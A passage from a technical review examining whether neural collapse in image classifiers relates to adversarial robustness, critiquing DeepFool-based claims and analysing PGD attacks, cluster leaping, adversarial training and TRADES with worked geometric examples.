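The typical gain was much smaller. Papyan and colleagues standardised their images to mean zero and standard deviation one, which makes a CIFAR-10 image about 55 units long, with each unit equal to roughly a quarter of the pixel range. If they measured lengths on those standardised images, a gain of 0.0252 times the image's length is a Euclidean distance of about 0.35 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, compared with the common $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5.

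The measure also differs from robust accuracy in that wrong predictions raise it if they are hard to change. DeepFool tries to change the predicted class, whether or not that class is correct. The VGG network on ImageNet finished with a test accuracy of 50.12%, so it probably misclassified about half the images in its average before the attack began.

### The same experiment with squared loss

Han, Papyan and Donoho (2021), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, repeated the experiment with mean squared error (MSE) loss, which compares the network's scores with a target of one for the correct class and zero for the others. They used the same three architecture families and five ten-class datasets, but left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because MSE loss needs an extra rescaling when there are many classes. The networks collapsed under this loss too, although two of the three trained on STL-10,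 which has larger images and few labelled examples, sometimes collapsed slowly or inconsistently.

With the squared loss, within-class scatter tended to shrink faster than with cross-entropy, and the DeepFool measure rose further, by a median of 0.1762 and a mean of 0.9278. Han and colleagues report that robustness was sometimes "several magnitudes better" with this loss. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) cites this finding as one reason to study the loss.

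Faster collapse accompanied greater robustness, which is consistent with a dose-response relationship, but eight of the 15 pairs also used networks of a different depth from those in the cross-entropy experiment. On CIFAR-10, for example, the ResNet had 18 layers with cross-entropy and 50 with the squared loss. Any of these differences could affect robustness.

Some of the squared-loss values are also too large to be the lengths of shortest perturbations. By the same arithmetic as before, the seven largest gains average at least 1.79 (assuming that the reported improvements are differences, like those in the accompanying accuracy table), so at least one network must have ended with an average above 1.79. Subtracting an image from itself gives the zero input, a perturbation of relative length 1. The network assigns the zero input to a single class, so every image it puts in another class has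 a shortest perturbation of relative length 1 or less. An image in the same class as the zero input can be changed to zero and then to the smallest-norm image of another class, for a total relative length of about 2 at most. With ten equally common classes, the true average therefore cannot be much above 1.1.

DeepFool must therefore have overestimated the shortest perturbation for at least one network, probably by a wide margin. Its tangent step is a plausible cause. If the score difference at an image is 10 and the local slope is 0.1, the first step is 100 units long, even if the scores steepen nearby and the boundary is only 1 unit away. DeepFool can overshoot in this way when a network becomes flatter around its images, even if the boundaries do not move. A few such failures affect the medians less than the means, but the medians are still computed from upper bounds.

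### A longer average perturbation with no robust accuracy

Even if every measured gain were real, a network could have those gains and still have no robust accuracy at a standard radius. Suppose the smallest perturbations that change the network's prediction on five correctly classified CIFAR-10 images have the following $\ell_2$ norms, on the 0 to 1 pixel scale.

| Image | First epoch with zero training error | Last epoch |
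|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Robust accuracy at radius 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at radius 128/255 (0.502) | 0% | 0% |

The average gain of 0.35 equals Papyan and colleagues' median gain, converted to CIFAR-10 units. The network has become four and a half times as hard to fool by the average measure, but an attacker using the common $\ell_2$ radius still fools it on every image.

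The usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 is even harder to withstand. If the boundary is roughly flat nearby, an image's $\ell_\infty$ distance to it equals the $\ell_2$ distance multiplied by $\|g\|_2/\|g\|_1$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score difference and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of its absolute entries. This ratio is about 1/44 if the 3,072 entries of $g$ are distributed like Gaussian draws. An $\ell_2$ distance of 0.45 then corresponds to a change of 2.6/255 per pixel value, about a third of the usual radius. An image would need an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.4 to withstand the full radius.

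The example shows that the early robustness claim doesn't contradict the 0% accuracy under PGD that Su and colleagues report for networks with standard training. Papyan and colleagues measured a change in average distance, while PGD at a fixed radius tests whether that distance is large enough.

### What else changes during the terminal phase

Papyan and colleagues write in their introduction that collapse "tends to occur simultaneously with" better robustness, but in their conclusion they make the stronger claim that it "aids in the improvement" of robustness. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim, because they tracked networks through ordinary training and did not vary collapse independently of other factors.

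Several other things changed over the same epochs. The learning rate fell by a factor of ten after one third of the epochs and again after two thirds (after half and three quarters on ImageNet). Weight decay acted throughout. Test accuracy also kept changing. With the squared loss, the ResNet's test accuracy on SVHN rose from 85.18% to 92.65% after it had reached zero training error. With cross-entropy, the DenseNet's test accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.04% to 62.38%. Choosing runs by final test error may also add a bias, because it favours runs that improved late.

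Weight decay is a particularly awkward confound because it can raise robustness without changing any measure of collapse. Take two training inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, from different classes, and a one-number feature

$$h(x) = a x_1 + b x_2 .$$

With $a=1$, the training features are $+1$ and $-1$ whatever the value of $b$, so collapse is complete from the start. The boundary $ax_1+bx_2=0$ lies $|a|/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ from each training input, which is 0.32 if $b$ starts at 3. The training loss does not depend on $b$, because $x_2$ is zero for both examples, so only weight decay changes $b$. As $b$ shrinks to zero, the distance grows to 1, while the training features need not move. In a real network, weight decay also promotes collapse, as the optimizer experiments showed, so collapse and robustness could rise together without either causing the other.

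Training length is easier to separate from collapse. Zhao and colleagues extended selected runs with Adam and AdamW from 200 to as many as 2,000 epochs and still concluded that full collapse requires coupled weight decay. Networks trained for the same number of epochs can therefore collapse to different degrees. Attacking pairs of such networks, matched on epochs, would show whether robustness tracks collapse when training length is fixed, although the type of weight decay would still differ within each pair.

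### Collapse on training images, attacks on test images

The DeepFool attacks were run on test images, but the evidence for collapse comes mostly from training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) examines how much of the collapse carries over to new images. It distinguishes collapse on the training set from two forms of collapse on new data. In the strong form, the feature of every new image converges to the point for its correct class (strictly, the most probable class given the image). In the weak form, each feature converges to one of the $C$ class points, but possibly the wrong one.

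Both definitions require convergence at every size of training set, which makes the strong form unrealistic. A network trained on ten images would have to classify all new images as well as the best possible classifier. The weak form is possible in principle, because added layers could replace each feature with a code for the network's decision. Every feature would then sit at one of $C$ points, even if the decisions were poor.

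Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five datasets for 80,000 SGD steps each and measured the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter. On the test sets, this ratio did not become negligible in any setting. On the training sets, it usually came close to zero, though not always on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, they also measured a weak form of collapse by grouping test features with a clustering algorithm instead of by label. The scatter was smaller but did not vanish, so misclassified images do not explain all of it, and many test features evidently lie between the clusters.

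A feature that already lies partway to another class's vertex has less distance to cover before its label changes. In the ten-class simplex with class means of length 1, a feature 30% of the way to another vertex is 0.30 from the boundary, compared with 0.745 for a feature at its own vertex.

When Hui and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images and stopped each run at the same very low training loss, scatter fell on the test set and rose on the training set. They caution that training scatter should vanish at every size if training continued indefinitely. Prach and Lampert found that robust performance also rises with the amount of data. A comparison across training-set sizes might therefore find that the networks with the tightest training clusters are the least robust, the reverse of what the early claim would suggest.

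Han and colleagues interpret similar evidence more favourably. They still see variability collapse on test data for many of their networks, though much more slowly than on training data, and they report that the final scatter tends to be larger for harder datasets. The two groups disagree mostly about the word "collapse", which Hui and colleagues reserve for scatter that vanishes at a fixed training-set size and Han and colleagues use for scatter that shrinks.

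Theory allows for both outcomes. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, proved that training a type of three-layer network on data from a well-separated distribution can produce both within-class collapse and vanishing test loss. By contrast, *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites evidence that networks collapse even when trained on random labels, which carry no information about new images.

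Some networks in practical use may not collapse much, even when fully trained. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked an NC1 estimate in a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and in the language model BERT on two text datasets. After an initial drop, the estimate stayed roughly level for the standard length of training, and it was similar on held-out data. The paper concerns accuracy on under-represented groups rather than adversarial attacks.

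### Delayed robustness

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) also found that robustness improves late in training, using fixed-radius attacks instead of DeepFool. They call this delayed robustness because a network begins to withstand adversarial examples long after it has fitted its training data. The idea extends grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has levelled off.

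Humayun and colleagues base their explanation on the regions into which a network divides its input space, not on class means. Many networks compute piecewise linear functions, which are linear within each region. They measure the density of these regions around the data, which they call local complexity, and find that it falls, rises and then falls again during training. In the last stage the network becomes closer to linear around its training points, and robustness to PGD appears. This late change could produce the rise in the DeepFool measure whether or not the features had collapsed to a simplex.

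*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reproduced the delay with AutoAttack, but only at small radii. On MNIST, each pixel could change by up to 0.03, less than a third of the 0.1 that Yang and colleagues treated as standard. The five-image example would lead us to expect robust accuracy at a small radius, but that accuracy does not imply robustness at a standard radius.

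*GrokAlign* (2025) ties delayed robustness more directly to input sensitivity. The Jacobian of a network is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, so its norm measures how strongly small input changes can affect the outputs. The paper proves that constraining this norm induces grokking, and it uses a training method based on this result to induce robustness. This evidence comes from a proof and an intervention rather than a correlation, and it favours input sensitivity over collapse as the property that matters for robustness.

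Han (2022), in *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks*, hoped to use collapse measurements on new data to predict a network's adversarial robustness, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have correlated the degree of collapse with robust accuracy across many networks or epochs. *CÆNL* (2026), which builds a training method around collapse, treats robustness as a separate empirical question. A useful study would measure input sensitivity and collapse on both training and test images, and report AutoAttack accuracy at several radii. If collapse still predicted robust accuracy among networks with similar input sensitivity, the early claim would have much better support than the DeepFool averages give it.

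## Attacks on classifiers that have collapsed

The DeepFool averages describe how far an image has to move before its label changes, but not where an attacked feature ends up or whether the simplex survives an attack of standard strength. Su and colleagues addressed both questions in a study published in November 2023 and revised a year later. They trained ordinary networks to the point of collapse, attacked the training images at a fixed radius, and applied the collapse measures to the attacked features. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the simplex no longer appeared in the measures. These results reflect both real damage to the geometry and the choice of label for an attacked image.

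### Networks, images and attacks

Su and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, a VGG11 and a pre-activation ResNet18 (a variant that normalises its inputs before each convolution). The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with images cropped to 160 by 160 pixels. They ran the training three times, using SGD for 400 epochs each time. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

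The attack on the CIFAR datasets was ten-step PGD at the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, with five steps on ImageNette. The paper also includes an $\ell_2$ version, but for networks with standard training it shows those results only on ImageNette.

The attack was recomputed at each measured epoch against the current network, so the collapse measures for attacked and clean images can be compared throughout the terminal phase. The measures converged towards zero on clean training images but not on attacked ones. If collapse made a network robust at this radius, the two sets of measures would have come together late in training.

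Vanishing gradients can make PGD fail this late in training, but they were not a problem here, because accuracy did not stay high under attack.

### Random noise of the same size

Any change to an image shifts its feature a little, so Su and colleagues used random noise as a control. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every pixel value. On a CIFAR image, this noise typically has about the same Euclidean length as the longest perturbation the attack can make. About a third of the pixel changes exceed the attack's limit, so the noise is, if anything, less restricted than the attack.

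The noise weakened collapse only slightly. A linear approximation shows why an attack has a much larger effect. Let $g$ be the gradient, with respect to the image, of a feature's position along the line from its own vertex to another. An attack with radius $\epsilon$ can move the feature by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ along that line, whereas noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ typically moves it by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. The first distance is about 44 times the second, the same factor as in the earlier conversion between $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances.

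In a classifier with ten classes and class means of length 1, an attack must move a feature 1.49 to carry it to another vertex. Random noise of the same size as an attack just strong enough to do this moves the feature about 0.034 along that line, well short of the boundary at 0.745. If the scatter is equal in all nine directions that the class means span, the NC1 trace rises from 0 to about 0.09. Real networks are not linear over this range, but the calculation agrees with what Su and colleagues saw and with Papyan and colleagues' theorem about random noise.

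### How the choice of label affects the measures

Su and colleagues first grouped the attacked images by true label, so an attacked image of a cat still counted as a cat even if the network now classified it as a dog. They found that the features no longer clustered by class and the class means no longer formed a simplex, and concluded that the attacked class means "do not form any geometrically-meaningful structure at all".

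That conclusion depends heavily on the labels, as an idealised case shows. Let ten classes sit exactly at the vertices $m_1,\dots,m_{10}$ of a simplex with unit length, and suppose an attack moves the images of each class to the other nine vertices in equal shares. Every feature still lies exactly on a vertex. Because the vertices sum to zero, the mean of class $c$ by true label is now

$$\mu'_c = \frac19\sum_{j\ne c} m_j = -\frac{m_c}{9}.$$

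The class means have shrunk to a ninth of their length and point the opposite way. If $P$ is the projection onto the span of the vertices, the between-class covariance was $P/9$ before the attack and is $P/729$ after it. The vertices are still equally full, so the total covariance is still $P/9$, and the remainder now counts as scatter within classes:

$$\Sigma_W' = \frac{P}{9}-\frac{P}{729}=\frac{80}{729}P, \qquad \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_B'^{\dagger}\,\Sigma_W'\big)=80\cdot 9=720 .$$

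The attack raises the NC1 trace from 0 to 720, although the features still occupy the same ten points. With a hundred classes, it would rise to 970,200. Grouping the images by the network's new predictions instead of their true labels returns the trace to 0.

Now suppose the attack instead moves every image of class $c$ to the vertex of class $c+1$, and every image of the last class to the vertex of the first. The network again misclassifies every image, but the simplex is intact and only its labels have changed places. The table gives Su and colleagues' measures for both cases.

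| Measure | Even spread, true labels | One target per class, true labels | Either case, predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 trace | 720 | 0 | 0 |
| NC2, lengths | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NC2, angles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NC3 | 6.32 | 4.71 | 0 |
| NC4 disagreement | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Spreading the attacked examples evenly over the other nine classes can explain why the features no longer cluster by true label, but not why the simplex is lost. The shrunken means $-m_c/9$ would still have equal lengths and equal angles, so both NC2 measures would stay at zero. In the real networks both measures rose, so something else must also have happened.

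An attack that moves images to the vertices unevenly can distort the simplex formed by the class means, even if every feature lands exactly on a vertex. Suppose three classes, A, B and C, have vertices of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart, and the attack sends every A to the vertex of B, every B to the vertex of A, and half the Cs to each. When the images are grouped by true label, the mean of C coincides with the overall mean, and the centred means of A and B have length 0.87 and point in opposite directions. The three class means therefore lie on a line instead of forming a triangle. When the images are grouped by predicted label, A and B each hold one and a half classes' worth of images and C holds none.

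Something similar probably happened in the experiments. Su and colleagues found that the predicted labels of attacked images were unevenly distributed across the classes, and they warn that some classes can be missing entirely, especially on CIFAR-100.

### Smaller radii

On CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues also attacked standardly trained networks at radii of 2/255 and 4/255, scaling the step size in proportion. The collapse measures worsened steadily as the radius grew, so perturbations smaller than 8/255 also degrade the simplex.

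It is hard to tell from NC1 what happens at the smaller radii. Return to the ten-class simplex and suppose that a share $f$ of each class moves to the other vertices evenly, while the rest stay where they are. The trace is then

$$9\left[\frac{1}{\left(1-\frac{10f}{9}\right)^2}-1\right].$$

| Share of images that move | Accuracy | NC1 trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 36.6 |
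| 80% | 20% | 720 |
| close to 90% | close to 10% | grows without limit |
| 100% | 0% | 720 |

When the attack succeeds on about 90% of images, the true label no longer predicts where a feature lies, so the feature means for the true labels all meet at the centre. The trace therefore has no fixed relation to how much damage the attack does, and it can even fall as the attack succeeds on more images.

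An attack can also raise the trace without fooling the network. If every feature moves 40% of the way to another vertex, with the directions again evenly spread, every image keeps its correct label but the trace rises to 4.6. An attack that moved 17% of the images all the way would produce the same trace, but the network would misclassify those images. Robust accuracy at each radius would distinguish the two cases, so it should always be reported with collapse measures on attacked data.

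### Cluster leaping

Su and colleagues then grouped the attacked images by the label the network gave them. They averaged the features in each group, subtracted the overall mean of the clean features, and compared the result with the clean class mean for the same label. The angles between the two were generally small compared with the 96.4 degrees between the simplex's vertices, but the lengths of the new means varied from class to class. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100.

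The attack moves a feature from its own class mean to the neighbourhood of another class mean, which they call cluster leaping. They consider this a substantive finding because an untargeted attack only maximises the loss on the true label. It has to move the feature away from the correct weight vector, but its objective doesn't specify where the feature should go.

In a fully collapsed ten-class network, all the wrong classes have equal probability at a clean feature of class $c$, so the loss rises fastest directly away from that class's vertex, $m_c$. An attack that followed this direction in feature space would push the feature towards $-m_c$, which is equally far from the other nine vertices. To reach one of those vertices, the attack must settle on a particular wrong class.

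However, small angles between averages are weaker evidence of leaping than they look. Suppose every attacked feature stops halfway along the line to a wrong vertex, right at the boundary, and the images that receive label $k$ come equally from the other nine classes. The average for label $k$ is then

$$\tfrac12 m_k + \tfrac12\left(-\tfrac19 m_k\right)\approx 0.44\,m_k ,$$

which points exactly at the clean vertex, although no single feature is anywhere near it. The contributions of the original classes cancel out. Even features pushed to the opposite points $-m_c$ would give averages at an angle of zero, with a length of one ninth, if the network split its ties evenly among the wrong classes.

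The lengths would help distinguish these cases, since a true leap gives a length near 1. Su and colleagues plot the lengths for one random seed and observe that they vary, but base their conclusion on the angles. The predicted labels in their networks were uneven, so the cancellation would have been incomplete. A histogram of the distance from each attacked feature to its nearest clean class mean would settle which case occurred.

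### A targeted attack with one destination per class

A targeted attack avoids both problems. Su and colleagues perturbed every image to make the classifier assign it to the next class in the list. In CIFAR-10's usual order, birds become cats, frogs become horses and trucks become aeroplanes. Every attack succeeded, so each predicted class contained as many images as before.

Each target group also comes from a single original class, so displacements from different classes don't cancel in the group's mean. If that mean lies partway along the line from its old vertex to its new one, this is visible in the angle.

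| Position of the group's mean on the line from old to new vertex | Angle to new vertex | Length |
|---|---|---|
| halfway (at the boundary) | 48° | 0.67 |
| three quarters | 19° | 0.76 |
| at the new vertex | 0° | 1 |
| half the distance beyond it | 18° | 1.63 |

When the attacked CIFAR-10 images were grouped by target class, some of the collapse properties reappeared. The angles between the class means converged to those of the simplex, and NC3 fell towards zero, so each mean lined up with the weight vector of its target class. In the ten-class simplex, means that stopped at the boundary would have an NC3 of 2.58 and an average angle error of 0.22, so the attack must have moved the means well beyond the boundary, until they pointed towards the new vertex.

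Su and colleagues checked this with two more angles between the attacked and clean class means. The first centres each set of means on its own overall average, and the second uses the raw means. The second is needed because centring would hide an attack that shifted all features by the same vector. The results supported their conclusion that the attacked simplex lies close to the clean one, and they found the same on CIFAR-100.

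The class means still differed in length, and the attacked features were still more scattered than the clean ones. The choice of labels cannot explain this in the targeted attack, because all images of a class have the same target. Grouping by target or by true label therefore produces the same ten groups and the same values for NC1 and for the lengths.

In the introduction, Su and colleagues write that attacked points end up "almost exactly" at the target vertex. The measurements do not support such a strong claim, because they establish only the direction of the group means. A mean with the right direction but twice the right length is one unit from the vertex, farther than the vertex is from the boundary. Since NC1 did not converge, individual features can also be far from their group's mean. Su and colleagues later describe the attacked features as a "norm-imbalanced less concentrated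 structure around the original simplex", which fits the data much better.

It is unclear how unequal the lengths were, because the measure also grows if the attack lengthens all the features by the same factor. The attack could well do this, because the cross-entropy loss for the target class keeps falling as a feature grows longer in the right direction, and PGD continues through all its steps even after the label has changed.

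The targeted attack also has a weakness as evidence for leaping. Its objective specifies the target class, so alignment with that class's weight vector is less surprising than in an untargeted attack. The result shows that a small perturbation can move a feature close to a vertex chosen without regard to how similar the classes look, but not that an untargeted attack would do the same. The circular pattern also tests only 10 of the 90 possible pairs of original and target class on CIFAR-10, and 100 of 9,900 on CIFAR-100.

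### How far the results reach

These experiments refute the claim that collapse by itself makes a network robust at standard radii. A single collapsed network with no robust accuracy would be enough, and Su and colleagues found the same result with two architectures and three datasets. The modest size of the networks doesn't weaken the refutation.

The evidence on where attacked features go comes from two small convolutional networks, and the leaping between clusters was seen on training images. Su and colleagues also attacked test images, but the features of those images do not collapse even when clean, so they have no tight clusters to leap between. Training images are in one respect harder to attack, because their features start at the vertices, far from any decision boundary.

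All the attacks belong to the PGD family, and the choice of attack affects the geometry. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so on a collapsed network it would leave features just past the boundary between two vertices, and there would be no leaping. Leaping therefore depends on both the network and an attack that uses its whole budget.

The study also doesn't compare networks that fit the training set equally well but collapse to different degrees. Every network with standard training collapsed and failed under attack, so the experiments can't show whether collapse makes a network slightly more robust, slightly less robust or neither. The results don't extend to networks trained to resist attacks, which behave differently.

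### Attacks that begin during training

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds images with a small trigger pattern and a false label to the training data. The trained network then assigns that label to any image with the trigger. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) found that on CIFAR-10, the features of triggered images from all the other classes lay in a compact region near the features of the target class.

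This looks much more like an exact leap than the result of a PGD attack does, probably because the network was trained on triggered images with the target label. The process that gathers ordinary examples of a class therefore gathered these as well. Standard training doesn't include the adversarial examples made afterward, so nothing in it requires their features to lie close together.

The backdoor also affects the rest of the geometry. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) found weaker collapse in networks trained on poisoned data than in clean ones. The mismatch between the weights and the class means stayed larger in the poisoned networks, and the disruption grew with the share of poisoned images. Triggered images can still form a tight group near the target class while the network as a whole departs further from a perfect simplex.

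### Vision transformers

A literature search up to October 2026 found no study that repeats these experiments on vision transformers, image-text models or language models, although one may exist among the papers that cite the original. Several studies measure collapse or test attacks, but not both.

Vision transformers, which apply the architecture used in language models to patches of an image, can collapse at least approximately. Rupa trained a small six-layer one on MNIST with the same sequence of losses as the other networks. Its within-class scatter levelled off at 1.5% to 2.1% of the between-class scatter. It met a relaxed threshold of 5% after 400 to 420 epochs but did not meet the strict threshold of 1% within 800. Rupa did not attack the network.

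That network's final normalisation step holds the length of its features nearly constant, at about 12.7. An attacker could therefore hardly change the length of an individual feature, so some of the unequal lengths that Su and colleagues found might disappear in an attack experiment on this network. Class means could still differ in length, because the more a class's features scatter, the shorter their mean.

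The closest study that includes attacks is *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Stevinson and colleagues trained a six-layer vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions followed by a linear classifier. When they attacked the networks with PGD, those with smaller bottlenecks had lower robust accuracy, even as a fraction of their accuracy on clean images.

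A ten-class simplex needs nine dimensions, so only the widest bottleneck can hold one. In two dimensions, ten evenly spaced vectors of length 1 are just 0.62 apart, which puts the boundary 0.31 from each vector instead of the simplex's 0.745. The experiment therefore suggests that separation between classes helps when the rest of the network stays the same. The evidence is imperfect because accuracy on unperturbed images also fell, from 81% with ten dimensions to 54% with two. Many images probably start closer to a boundary when the bottleneck is narrower, and dividing by clean accuracy does not correct for that.

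Stevinson and colleagues also studied a toy network in which they could calculate the best attack exactly. The input consists of $k$ groups of numbers, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. A linear encoder $W_e$ compresses the input to $m$ dimensions, where each class $j$ has a direction $v_j$. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the perturbation that moves an input most effectively from class $j$ to class $k$ is

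$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (v_k - v_j).$$

Attacks found by PGD pointed almost exactly in this direction, with average cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. When the bottleneck was wide enough for all class directions to be perpendicular, a thousand attempts produced no adversarial example, defined as an input whose predicted class changes while its correct class stays the same. If the class directions form a simplex, the formula implies the attacked feature moves in a straight line from one vertex to the other, as in cluster leaping.

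Representing features in perpendicular directions does not always protect a network, though. In a second toy task, a network learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after division. It represented the quantities it needed in perpendicular directions, yet PGD changed its answer with a perturbation of length 0.17, when the original input vector for each number had length 1. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition can cause vulnerability but is not necessary for it. They did not measure collapse, and they stopped each attack as soon as the prediction changed, so their results cannot confirm or refute leaping in transformers.

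*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compares each internal vector that a vision transformer produces for an attacked image with the corresponding vector for the clean image. This comparison can show how far an attack has moved a vector, but determining whether the vector has moved towards another class would require the class means.

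### Image-text and language models

An image-text model such as CLIP learns to place images and their captions close together in one vector space. It classifies an image by picking the class whose name has the nearest text vector. These text vectors serve as the last layer's weights, but the model never trained on the classes as a balanced set, so there is no particular reason to expect the vectors to form a simplex. Repeating the leaping experiment on such a model would require either fine-tuning it into the terminal phase or measuring leaping relative to the text vectors' actual arrangement.

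In *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, Zhu et al. project CLIP's vectors for attacked images onto the space spanned by the class texts' vectors, then match several altered views of each image to the texts. Their method improved performance under PGD attacks by an average of 6.7% on ImageNet and its variants. Projection would not move an image vector that an attack had placed exactly on a wrong class's text vector, so the gain hints that attacks on CLIP also displace vectors in directions unrelated to the classes. However, the matching step may account for much of the gain.

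*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a new detector of attacked images with four that use the geometry of image vectors. One of the four uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a cluster relative to the cluster's spread. This kind of detector would miss an attacked image if its vector moved exactly into another class's cluster, but the scatter and unusual lengths that Su and colleagues found could reveal the attack. The new detector had the best average score on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but the study did not measure where attacked vectors lie relative to a simplex.

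Language models are further from the original setting. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan list the conditions under which collapse normally appears: training towards zero loss, labels without noise, balanced classes, and no more classes than feature dimensions. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment, so each possible fragment is a class. None of the conditions holds in this case. Common words occur far more often than rare ones, and many sentences have several reasonable continuations. The number of classes also rules out a full simplex. A model that chooses among 50,000 fragments would need features with at least 49,999 dimensions, and typical models have a few thousand.

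The attack would need a new definition as well. Text changes by whole characters or words, so a limit of 8/255, which allows small changes to pixel values, has no direct equivalent. An experimenter could perturb the continuous vectors that represent the input words, or fine-tune the model to sort texts into a few balanced classes. The second option would stay closer to the experiments on images. However, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* found no strong sign of collapse in BERT after the usual amount of training, so the experimenter would first have to train the model for longer and check that it had collapsed.

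## Collapse in networks trained to resist attacks

Su and colleagues then trained new networks with adversarial training and with TRADES, keeping the two architectures, the datasets and the attack settings from their tests of networks with standard training. Networks trained with either method withstood the attack on their training images, but only adversarial training produced neural collapse.

### Two simplexes under adversarial training

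After 400 epochs of adversarial training, the networks classified every training image correctly, with or without a perturbation. Su and colleagues measured collapse separately on the clean images and on the perturbed images used for training in the same epoch. Both sets of measures fell as the loss approached zero. The clean and perturbed features each formed a simplex, with both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks and on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

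The collapse of the clean features is a little surprising, because adversarial training never computes the loss on clean images. Part of the reason is that the clean image is itself within the attack radius, so if the loss is almost zero on the worst image in that radius, it must also be almost zero on the clean one. But a low loss does not by itself put a feature at its class mean, and the clean features were more tightly clustered than the perturbed ones. The attack probably moves each feature away from its class mean in a direction that depends on the image, and training removes most but not all of this extra scatter. Gaussian noise made no visible difference to the measures.

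Su and colleagues compared the two simplexes by tracking the average angle between each class's clean and perturbed means. The angle grew at first, then gradually fell towards zero. Their explanation is that early in training the network has barely learned the classes, so an attack has little to disrupt. As clean clusters form, attacks succeed more often and the perturbed means move away from the clean ones. The angle shrinks once the network learns to classify the perturbed images too.

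They conclude that the two simplexes are "exactly the same", but angles alone cannot show this. If every perturbed class mean were 20% shorter than the clean one, the angle between the two simplexes would still be zero. The difference in length would not matter for classification. When all the clean means have equal length, any positive multiple of $m_c$ is closer to $m_c$ than to any other class mean, so the nearest-class-mean classifier would still assign the shortened mean to the right class.

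Su and colleagues also found that the nearest-mean rule withstands the perturbations that PGD computes against the network. An attack aimed at the rule itself might be more effective, as with any defence.

Standard and adversarial training thus both lead to collapse on clean training images, but the attack reduces accuracy on those images to 0% after standard training and leaves it at 100% after adversarial training. One therefore cannot tell from collapse on clean images whether a network resists the attack. The toy feature maps likewise had identical collapse measures but very different margins.

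Su and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 at radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, and tested all of them on images perturbed by up to 8/255. The perturbed features came closer to collapse as the training radius increased, with no threshold above which the simplex suddenly became stable. A network trained at 2/255 has learned to keep features in place only under perturbations up to a quarter of the test radius, so one would expect its perturbed features to collapse only partially.

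### Robustness without collapse under TRADES

With TRADES, both terms of the loss approached zero, so the networks classified their clean training images correctly and gave nearly the same predictions on the perturbed versions. But the collapse measures on both kinds of image stayed roughly ten times larger than under adversarial training, and the class means did not approach a simplex, even long after the terminal phase began. Su and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, and with $\ell_2$ attacks.

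| Training method | Collapse on clean training images | Collapse on attacked training images | Accuracy on attacked training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | no | 0% |
| Adversarial | yes | yes, with more scatter | 100% |
| TRADES | no | no | close to 100% |

Collapse is not necessary for robustness, because the TRADES networks are robust on their training images and have not collapsed. The lack of collapse does not seem to make them less robust on new images either. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks to convergence on CIFAR-10, and final accuracy on attacked test images was 49.4% with TRADES and 48.6% with adversarial training. They did not measure collapse, but their results do not suggest that a network loses robustness by not collapsing.

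A tenfold difference in the collapse measures is also less damaging than it sounds, because robustness requires features to stay within their class's region, which is far larger than a point. Suppose the class means of a ten-class simplex have length 1, and features scatter around them evenly in the nine directions that the means span. If the root-mean-square distance from a feature to its class mean is $s$, the NC1 trace is $9s^2$. A trace of 0.09 then corresponds to a distance of 0.1, and a trace ten times larger to a distance of 0.32. Even with the larger trace, the scatter toward any one boundary is only a third of that distance, about 0.11, while the boundary is 0.745 from the class mean. Nearly every feature would therefore stay on the correct side in both cases.

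The counterexample has two weaknesses. Su and colleagues used one code base for adversarial training and another for TRADES, so the runs may have differed in more than the loss. A difference in weight decay would be a particular concern, because Zhao and colleagues found that it strongly affects collapse. The runs also ended at a fixed epoch, after two cuts had reduced the learning rate to a hundredth of its starting value, and collapse might have appeared much later. Later collapse would still not support the claim that robustness requires collapse, because the networks were already robust on their training images without it.

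### Why the two methods might differ

No published experiment appears to have tested why TRADES prevents or delays collapse. The explanations below are conjectures based on the form of the two losses.

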